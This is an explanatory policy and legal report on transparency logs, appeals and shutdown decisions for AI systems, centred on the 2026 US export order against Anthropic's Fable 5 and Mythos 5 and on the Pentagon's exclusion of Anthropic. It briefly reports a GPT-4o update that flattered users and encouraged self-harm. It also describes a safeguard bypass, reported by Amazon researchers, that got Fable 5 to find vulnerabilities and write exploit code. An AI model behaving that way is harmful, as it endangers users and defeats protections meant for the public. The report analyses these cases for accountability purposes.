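# Transparency logs and appeal rights for decisions to shut down AI systems

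## Who can shut down an AI system, and what accountability requires

An AI model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as text or computer code. An AI agent is a system built around a model that also takes actions, such as running software, sending messages or buying things, with limited human involvement. Governments, developers and online stores can take a model or agent out of use after its release, sometimes within hours and without giving reasons. A shutdown decision is any decision that ends or limits the availability of a model or agent.

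Transparency logs and appeal rights could help hold such decisions to account. A transparency log is a public, append-only record whose operator cannot alter or drop entries without leaving evidence. The web already uses such logs to expose wrongly issued security certificates. An appeal right entitles the party affected by a decision to have someone other than the decision-maker examine it. AI law offers little guidance on either. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping a system. None of the forty gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again. Many of the useful precedents therefore come from other fields that have long had to stop things quickly.

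### Kinds of shutdown decision, and who takes them

In a revocation, the decision-maker withdraws a credential, licence or permission that a system needs to operate. The Agent Name Service (ANS), a proposed protocol for proving who is behind an agent, provides a simple example. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) ties each agent's certificate to an internet domain name and requires the registry to revoke the registration if the domain passes to a new operator.

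A restriction limits who may use a system or what they may use it for, but leaves it running. For example, OpenAI can bar the owner of a custom GPT (a tailored version of ChatGPT) from sharing it, though the owner may still be able to use it privately. A delisting removes a system from a store, registry or approved list where users or other systems find it. The official MCP Registry is a public catalogue of servers that connect AI models to outside tools and data. It delists a server that contains malware or spam by changing its status to "deleted", but the server itself may keep running.

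An order to restrict access to an AI system can have the effect of shutting it down. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, told the developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the order. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and Perez.

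States are only one of five kinds of decision-maker. Regulators can order emergency stops in almost every field, from aviation to export control, although Perez finds no AI-specific American legal instrument that grants a power to halt a running system. A developer that hosts its own model can revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model, three of the measures listed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). A cloud host, which rents out the computers, can cut off a model it did not build. Stores control whether users can find a system. For example, OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* allow the company to remove an approved plugin from the ChatGPT directory if it later finds a violation. An agent registry controls the credentials that other systems use to recognise an agent.

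Accountability depends partly on who orders the shutdown. A government agency has to defend its orders under administrative law if someone sues. A private store is bound first by terms it wrote itself, and it may compete with the products it removes. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an analysis of when platforms should admit the AI agents that users send to them, addresses this conflict of interest by treating evidence that safety claims are "a pretext for exclusion" as grounds for revising the certification rules.

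### Two opposite errors

A decision-maker can shut down a safe system or leave a dangerous one running. Perez illustrates both errors with the red stop button on an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of a station escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But because anyone may press the button, someone can also press it without cause, and a sudden stop can injure riders.

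Acting quickly reduces the risk of one of these errors but increases the risk of the other. A dangerous system keeps doing harm while officials deliberate, and an agent with access to a company's files or trading account can do a lot of damage in an afternoon. If officials act at once, they have to rely on the evidence available that day, and an early report of a fault may be mistaken or exaggerated. A good procedure cannot remove this trade-off, but it can produce better evidence sooner or make a wrong decision easier to undo.

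Some evidence suggests that missed stops are common. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the obstacle was mostly a lack of clear legal authority in cases of fraud, deepfakes or biased scoring, and a lack of technical means in cases involving vehicles, robots or agents. These figures cannot show whether missed stops are more common than wrongful shutdowns, because a database of harms done by AI is unlikely to include safe systems that someone wrongly switched off.

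Overly broad shutdowns also do damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the order, faulting the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. Rigs still left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permitting fell sharply, and two drillers later went bankrupt.

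Developers and regulators have different incentives when deciding whether to shut down an AI system. A developer loses revenue when it withdraws its own model, so it has a motive to wait. A regulator loses no revenue by ordering a withdrawal, but it may be blamed for a disaster it failed to prevent.

### Record, reasons, review and remedy

Accountability for a shutdown decision has four parts that people often conflate. A record shows that someone made the decision and when. A statement of reasons gives the affected party the facts and rule behind the decision. In a review, someone other than the decision-maker examines the decision. A remedy puts a wrong decision right, for example by restoring access or paying compensation.

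Any of these can exist without the others. Suppose a registry revokes the certificate of an agent that books hotels. Under the ANS draft, the registry enters the revocation in a public log, and anyone can later prove that it happened. But the agent's operator has no procedure for contesting the revocation, because Courtney and colleagues leave dispute arbitration to a future paper on governance.

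By contrast, owners of custom GPTs, which OpenAI plans to start retiring on 11 December 2026, can appeal a restriction on sharing. According to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*, the company will email the outcome to the account that owns the GPT. The procedure doesn't include a public log entry, so outsiders cannot use it to learn how often OpenAI restricts a GPT by mistake.

The MCP Registry comes closer to offering both. It normally keeps a delisted server's details public, and it accepts appeals as posts on its page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. However, it gives little explanation for removals. According to its guidance for other catalogues, a server labelled "deleted" might be spam, malware or illegal, but the label does not specify which. The registry may also overwrite the details in extreme cases, such as when the text itself is unlawful, so its public record is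 weaker evidence than a transparency log.

A successful review can also change little. When the court blocked the drilling moratorium, the Department of the Interior withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The trial court treated this as contempt, but the appeals court disagreed because the injunction covered only the order it named. Relief may also come from the body that imposed the restriction. The Commerce Department lifted its June limits on Anthropic's models on 30 June after its own review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

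The record also helps people who do not dispute the decision but need to know about it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that, at common law, a company that has presented an AI agent as authorised remains bound to a third party who deals with that agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation. If a supplier unknowingly shipped goods ordered by an agent that had lost its authority that morning, the company would owe the price. A public entry could reduce such cases, though whether it counts as notice to outsiders depends on legislation. The record also has to be kept after the permission ends. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) favours four states for an agent's credential (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that a credential can be revoked without deleting it or losing the audit trail.

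### Hearings, stays and the burden of proof

The timing of a review matters as much as its existence. A prior hearing lets the affected party respond before a decision takes effect. It can catch an obvious mistake, such as a fault report that concerns a different model, but it takes time and warns an operator who may be acting in bad faith. In an emergency, courts usually review a decision only after it has taken effect. Perez notes that agencies' stop orders work this way, taking effect without a judge's approval.

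A stay is an order that suspends a decision during a review. Without one, a developer may win an appeal after its customers have moved elsewhere. Custom GPTs get no stay, so a restricted GPT remains closed to wider sharing until the appeal ends. The owner cannot edit it during that time, and so has to choose between appealing and changing the GPT to comply with the rules. Courts can give similar relief through a preliminary injunction, which blocks a measure before the court has decided the whole case, but the US Supreme Court held in 2008 that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough to justify one.

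The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the type on 13 March 2019, before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban in November 2020, but each aircraft still needed a set of corrections before it could fly. For those twenty months, the burden lay on those who wanted to resume flights. The court in the drilling case put the burden on the government, which had to justify treating all rigs alike. Evidence about a newly found flaw in an AI model will seldom be conclusive on the first day, so who bears the burden may decide the outcome of an urgent case.

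One way to ration prior hearings is to sort cases by the quality of the evidence. *Delegation Rights* would let a platform suspend an agent for documented breaches, such as an expired access token or a verified privacy breach. If the risk can be disputed or repaired, the agent would get notice, time to fix the fault, an appeal and a route back to certification. The ANS draft instead sorts by the severity of the measure. When enough independent monitors report a mismatch between an agent and its registration, and the registry confirms it, the registry first publishes a "suppression", which it can reverse and which leads search services to drop the agent. Permanent revocation can follow. This ordering makes early mistakes less harmful, but an agent that nobody can find for a week still loses a week's business.

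### Hosted models and published weights

All of this assumes that a shutdown decision works, which depends on who holds the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on computers it controls and users send in requests, so it can withdraw the model from everyone within hours. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download.

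*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recounts OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. It could stop offering the file, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

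An order to shut down an open-weight model can therefore do little more than get it delisted. Hosting sites can take the files down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but determined users can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. Milder measures fail too, because the publisher of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install an update, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can apply a fix for all its users at once.

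The effect of a stay therefore depends on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. If a court stays an order against a hosted model and later upholds it, the developer can still switch the model off for everyone. A stay for an open-weight model may defeat the order, because people can keep downloading copies, and 3 million downloads a month is about 100,000 a day. If millions of copies are already in circulation, though, another week may make little difference. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* concludes that developers should not publish the weights of the most capable systems at all, which moves the decisive judgment to before release. However, publishing weights also protects users from wrongful shutdowns, because people who have downloaded a model can keep running it. If a government or company wrongly shuts down a hosted model, everyone who depends on it loses access.

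Cases as different as a web certificate and a robotaxi can be compared on six points: how quickly the decision is made, what reasons the affected party is given, how public the record is, who reviews the decision, when the review is due, and what the remedy is if the decision was wrong.

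## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later a US export-control order led it to withdraw both. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for general use and, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), had safeguards to stop everyday users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biological capabilities. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

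### From the letter to the lifting

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. This cut off users including the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models.

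The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Two days later, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the legal basis and the technical evaluations, and asked whether other models had the same capability, whether officials had warned Anthropic beforehand, and what it would take to restore access. They wanted a reply by 26 June and offered to hear part of it in a classified session. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a California company that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, sued the government.

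Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction. On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

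Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Lutnick cited a new risk evaluation and commitments by Anthropic as grounds for lifting the controls. The company had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving the models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

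### How an "is informed" letter works

US export controls mostly work through published lists of goods, technologies and destinations that require a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs them, can also use an "is informed" letter to impose a licence requirement on a single company without changing the lists.

When BIS decides that a kind of export carries an unacceptable risk, it writes to the company, and the licence requirement takes effect at once, with no public comment period. The company can stop exporting or apply for a licence. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve the letter itself (S&P Global, 2026). According to a summary by Cyber Security News (2026), the June letter kept the requirement in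 force until BIS sent another letter to change or cancel it.

Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and it does not publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes such letters as familiar but the June order as unprecedented in breadth, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

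Lutnick relied on two provisions, and neither is a good fit for an order that broad. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, permits a letter when there is an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence" use in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. In BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, that term means work on listed military items in support of an armed service's intelligence organisation. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

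The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, has no list of countries. It allows Commerce to place interim controls on emerging technology, including by informing one person that a licence is required. But an interagency process must have identified the technology as essential to national security, and that process must include a public comment period. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were three days old, Commerce would have to show that an earlier process had identified technology of their kind. Kessler testified that the order went through no interagency review and that none was required, a position that is easier to defend under section 744.22 than under section 4817.

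### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Both provisions cover exports and related transfers, and it is unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Users of a hosted model receive its replies, but the model stays on the developer's servers. Commerce treated this access as a "release" of the model. Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

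Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reads the word too broadly. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology, and a Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. Commerce's best reply may be that access allows distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories copy its models this way. But the export rules exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

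BIS's past advice also counts against the order. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests many legislators thought the department lacked it. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes spell out a power an agency already has.

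*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers two theories that might serve the government better. Commerce could control the weights, which are plainly technology, but these never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. The order would then reach little beyond Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers the company needed to fix the problem. Alternatively, Commerce could control particular outputs, because instructions for a cyberattack may be "information necessary" to develop or use a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter named the two models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. On either theory, a lawful order would probably have been narrower, and Fable 5 could have kept running for most people.

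A further objection concerns free expression. Legion argues in its complaint that Fable 5 and its outputs are "informational materials," which US sanctions law protects from control. Harvard Law Review says the export regulations lack this protection. However, section 4817 bars Commerce from using its emerging-technology power on anything the protection covers, so Legion's argument would apply directly to one of the order's two legal grounds.

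The day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. The lawyers who wrote after the letter was published were more doubtful. No court has yet publicly ruled on the question.

### Two accounts of the danger

Both sides agree that the order was a response to Amazon researchers finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The two sides disagree about how serious this was and how Anthropic responded.

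David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, that it made a cyberweapon operable, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks presented the export order as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. An unnamed senior official made a similar complaint in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, adding that the company's unwillingness to address the concerns had damaged trust.

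Lutnick gave less factual detail. His first letter cited the legal provisions, and his second referred to "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would end up with the wrong users. After *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, Kessler denied that the order rested on a phone call. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models.

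Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its statement of 12 June, it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the flaws the model had found were minor and already known. It also said that the US government, the UK institute and private testers had helped it attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and that none had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow bypass, so applying the same standard to all developers would halt almost all new releases.

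When the controls ended, Anthropic published more detailed results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026). It reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic was testing its own product, though anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the tests. Its earlier account had not mentioned the exploit code. The existence of this code makes the government's alarm easier to understand.

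Anthropic had trained a new filter by then, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government could fairly point out that a fix was feasible and that Anthropic completed it only after the order. Anthropic had already argued that the behaviour was routine defensive work and that the new filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It added that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, Commerce's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that had alarmed its leadership, although a system that is strong overall can still have one serious flaw.

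Anthropic did not address Sacks's claim that it had refused to fix or withdraw the model in either statement. The claim matters for accountability because a warning with time to respond would have been a rough form of prior hearing. In two of their twelve questions, the House members asked when officials first raised the concern and whether Anthropic received the facts and a chance to act on them.

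Much of the remaining disagreement is about what should count as a danger. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests. Under an incremental-risk test, a government asks whether a model lets an adversary do something new, so Anthropic's comparison with other models would be close to decisive. Under a capability test, a government restricts any model that has a dangerous ability, so the comparison is irrelevant. The incremental-risk test avoids hurting American firms for no gain. The capability test lets a government act before a new ability spreads, after which it may be too late to take it back. It is also easier to apply, since officials do not need to know what every other model can do. Lutnick's letter did not commit the government to either test, so Anthropic could not tell which one it had to meet.

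### Routes of appeal

The most direct formal step open to Anthropic was to apply for a licence. An application would not have tested whether the order was right, and under section 744.22 BIS must start from a presumption of refusal. A company with hundreds of millions of users could also hardly have applied for a licence for each one.

It could also have asked BIS to reconsider. Under BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a BIS administrative action may appeal to the Under Secretary, and that wording may be broad enough to cover a customer. The exclusions in BIS's *Appeal from an administrative action* include new regulations and orders that strip someone of export privileges, neither of which obviously describes a letter imposing a licence requirement on one company. But the Under Secretary would be poorly placed to overrule the order, because he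 runs the bureau that issued it and reports to Lutnick, who signed it.

Courts are independent of the agency but can review only part of its decision. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can normally ask a federal court to set aside an agency's action as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. The U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* exempts most export-control decisions from that review and from the Act's rules on public comment. A challenger can still argue that the agency exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

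These arguments are hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company challenged its place on the Entity List, Commerce's public list of foreign parties that exporters may not supply without a licence. Commerce had concluded that the company used forced labour, which the company denied. The company sought an injunction, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but was refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal (Midpage, *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd*). Moloney (2025) wants to preserve the bureau's authority over national security but finds that such listings often lack transparency, take a long time and get limited judicial review.

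A court reviewing the June order could decide whether hosted access is an export, because that concerns the limits of Commerce's power. It would have much less room to decide whether the bypass was dangerous enough to justify a worldwide restriction, which was the main disagreement between Anthropic and the government.

Legion, an American company, sued the US government over the order, which directly covered some of its developers because they are Canadians working from Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion based its case partly on a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction in the meantime. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion argued that AI advances so quickly that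 a company cannot catch up after a suspension. Other customers with contracts, cloud companies that resell the models and Anthropic's foreign employees could plausibly have shown a similar injury.

The government lifted the order seven days after Legion sued, and no ruling in the case has been reported. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that is no longer in effect. They can make an exception when the government could easily repeat its action, and Lutnick expressly reserved the right to do so, which would help Legion argue for one. Still, an agency can impose an order of this kind, keep it in force for eighteen days and withdraw it before any judge considers it.

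Anthropic was not a party to Legion's case. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being labeled a supply-chain risk, a decision that a judge struck down in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In the export dispute, it negotiated instead. This probably brought the models back sooner than litigation would have, but it also let the government ask for more. To get the June order lifted, Anthropic accepted conditions on its future models that a court reviewing the order would have had no reason to impose.

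### What the government could have published, and when

Commerce had some good reasons for secrecy. Publishing a working bypass before a fix exists would help attackers, and identifying the people who report such flaws could discourage others from reporting them. But these reasons justify withholding only particular facts, and they weaken over time.

On the first day, Commerce could have announced the order, the models it covered, its legal provisions, the general nature of the concern and how to appeal. Anthropic published most of this within hours. Even the full letter would have revealed little, because Lutnick had left out the evidence. The usual case for keeping "is informed" letters private is also weak here. A letter about chip sales may concern a specific foreign buyer, and publishing it would warn that buyer. The June order had no such target, and millions of people noticed its effects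 immediately.

The government also owed Anthropic a fuller explanation than it owed the public. A developer cannot fix a flaw that nobody has properly described to it. Because Anthropic already had the model and everything needed to misuse it, giving the company a confidential written statement of reasons, with the Amazon report attached, would have created almost no additional risk. Anthropic says it instead had to work out which report prompted the order.

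By the fifth day, 16 June, Bloomberg had published the letter and Sacks had made serious accusations in public. Just Security suggested that Commerce issue guidance on the nature of the threat, the steps that would resolve it and the likelihood that other models had similar weaknesses. Commerce could safely have described the threat and the steps in general terms, since both models were offline. Naming another vulnerable model would have directed attackers to it, but Commerce could have said that it was testing other models without saying which ones had failed.

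It could also have described how serious the bypass was without explaining how it worked. Anthropic later proposed scoring bypasses by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily they can be discovered. No agreed scale existed in June, and a developer has an interest in how such a scale is drawn, but officials could have addressed the same four points in a paragraph.

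Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials acted partly because they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it. If the report is true, a longer silence might have been justified, because an early announcement could have shown the group what US intelligence knew. Commerce could have put that reason in a sealed entry, which keeps the text secret but allows a later check that it hasn't been changed.

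By 30 June there was a fix, and Anthropic published a general account of the bypass, its test results and the repair. Commerce could have released its own assessment at the same time, with any intelligence removed, and explained why it no longer considered the risk unacceptable. The public learned about the later letters largely through journalists who had seen them. Axios saw the letter of 26 June, and DW attributes its account of the terms for lifting the order to a letter seen by Reuters.

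US law already gives some support to disclosing the reasons for a decision while keeping sensitive information secret. The export regulations contain a procedure for protecting national security information during court review, so a case can go ahead even when some of the evidence is secret. WorldECR (2025) reports that in October 2025 a federal judge found that BIS could not withhold records about a Chinese chipmaker's listing just by stating that disclosure would cause harm. But the law firm that won the ruling had requested the records in September 2023, and a two-year delay makes a right to information of little use against an order that lasts less than three weeks.

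### Calls for a statutory procedure

Two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay on AI policy that the government be able to block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors found to pose unacceptable risks. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* explains that he wanted to require qualified third parties to test models for cyber and biological risks, loss of control, and the automation of research that could make these risks worse. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The government used this kind of power in the June order without the outside assessment or the protections.

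Rozenshtein reaches a similar conclusion without taking Anthropic's side on the facts. He argues that Congress must write meaningful standards and a defined process if the government wants to treat advanced models as national-security assets that it can switch on and off. One reason is suspicion of favouritism. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as vindicating the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Neither proves that Commerce acted out of hostility, but a published standard would have let outsiders check whether the department treated Anthropic like other companies.

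Even with a statute, deciding how tightly to control a model would be hard. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that controls that are too loose arm adversaries, while those that are too tight cost American firms revenue and push foreign customers to develop alternatives. He also doubts that any technical fix for a model's safeguards will be permanent. If he is right, Congress would have to specify how serious a bypass must be before officials may act, and who decides, because it could not sensibly require a model to have no bypasses.

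The administration has preferred a voluntary system. An executive order of 2 June, issued before the dispute, told agencies to set up a framework in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. It also set an August deadline for a formal process to assess models' cyber abilities. In his July testimony, Kessler called this order the current framework and said he expected more rules on model releases, though he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

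Under the voluntary system, the government can ask a developer to restrict a model without issuing an order, so a developer that agrees has no letter to publish or decision to appeal. On the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI said it was releasing its next models to a small group of trusted partners first, at the government's request, and described this as a short-term step. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit their models if they did not follow the voluntary path.

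## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the two court rulings

Three months before the export order, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used two statutes at once, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. A federal judge in California ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The courts disagreed on whether the Pentagon could act first and hear Anthropic's objections later.

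### What a supply-chain risk designation does

Software that an army depends on can fail because someone tampered with it before delivery. A supply-chain risk designation lets an agency keep a supplier it distrusts out of sensitive contracts, including as a subcontractor. In Anthropic's case, the designation restricted the use of Claude, the company's family of models, but Claude kept running for everyone else. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department told the California court that defence contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They could even use it, under a general licence, to write software for a military system.

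*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the first statute, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code. The statute covers military systems used for purposes such as intelligence, command and weapons, and addresses the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert one of these systems. The secretary does not have to hear the supplier before acting, but must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell Congress which measures the department considered. A supplier can challenge the decision in an ordinary federal trial court.

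Section 4713 of Title 41, which Congress passed in 2018, works differently, as the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains. It applies to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate an agency's information technology. The agency head normally has to notify the supplier and let it respond before deciding. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency head may "temporarily delay" the notice but must provide it and a chance to respond as soon as practicable. The supplier has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review the decision.

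### From a contract dispute to two lawsuits

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and at first the Pentagon did not treat these restrictions as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

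The Pentagon objected because Hegseth did not want a supplier to hold a veto over military decisions. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, later testified that Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits.

On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that he would designate it a supply-chain risk unless it accepted the Pentagon's term by 5 pm on 27 February. He also raised the possibility of declaring the company essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused the term on 26 February.

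At 3:47 pm on the 27th, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and that the decision was final. Several agencies began cutting off Claude that day.

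The formal reasons came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated Monday 2 March, Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. According to its brief to the D.C. Circuit (Anthropic, 2026), it received the full section 4713 determination on 19 March, the day the government filed its opposition to a stay.

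On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the president's ban, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. In the other case, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to stay the section 4713 designation, though it agreed to hear the case quickly. The Pentagon formally refused to reconsider that designation on 3 June, according to MLex's *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination* (2026). Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that the government should have told it sooner.

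### When the government must give notice first

The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the federal government deprives anyone, including a company, of liberty or property. Under the "stigma-plus" rule, damage to a company's reputation triggers this protection only when the government also takes away a legal right, such as eligibility for public contracts.

The D.C. Circuit (2026) applied that rule on 18 August to Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had publicly listed as a "Chinese military company". The court sent the matter back to the Pentagon but left the label in place. Nine days later, Judge Lin relied heavily on the decision, reading it to mean that an agency must show a particular need for speed to label an organisation a national security risk without notice. Otherwise, the agency must first notify the organisation, disclose the unclassified material it plans to rely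 on, and let the organisation respond at least in writing.

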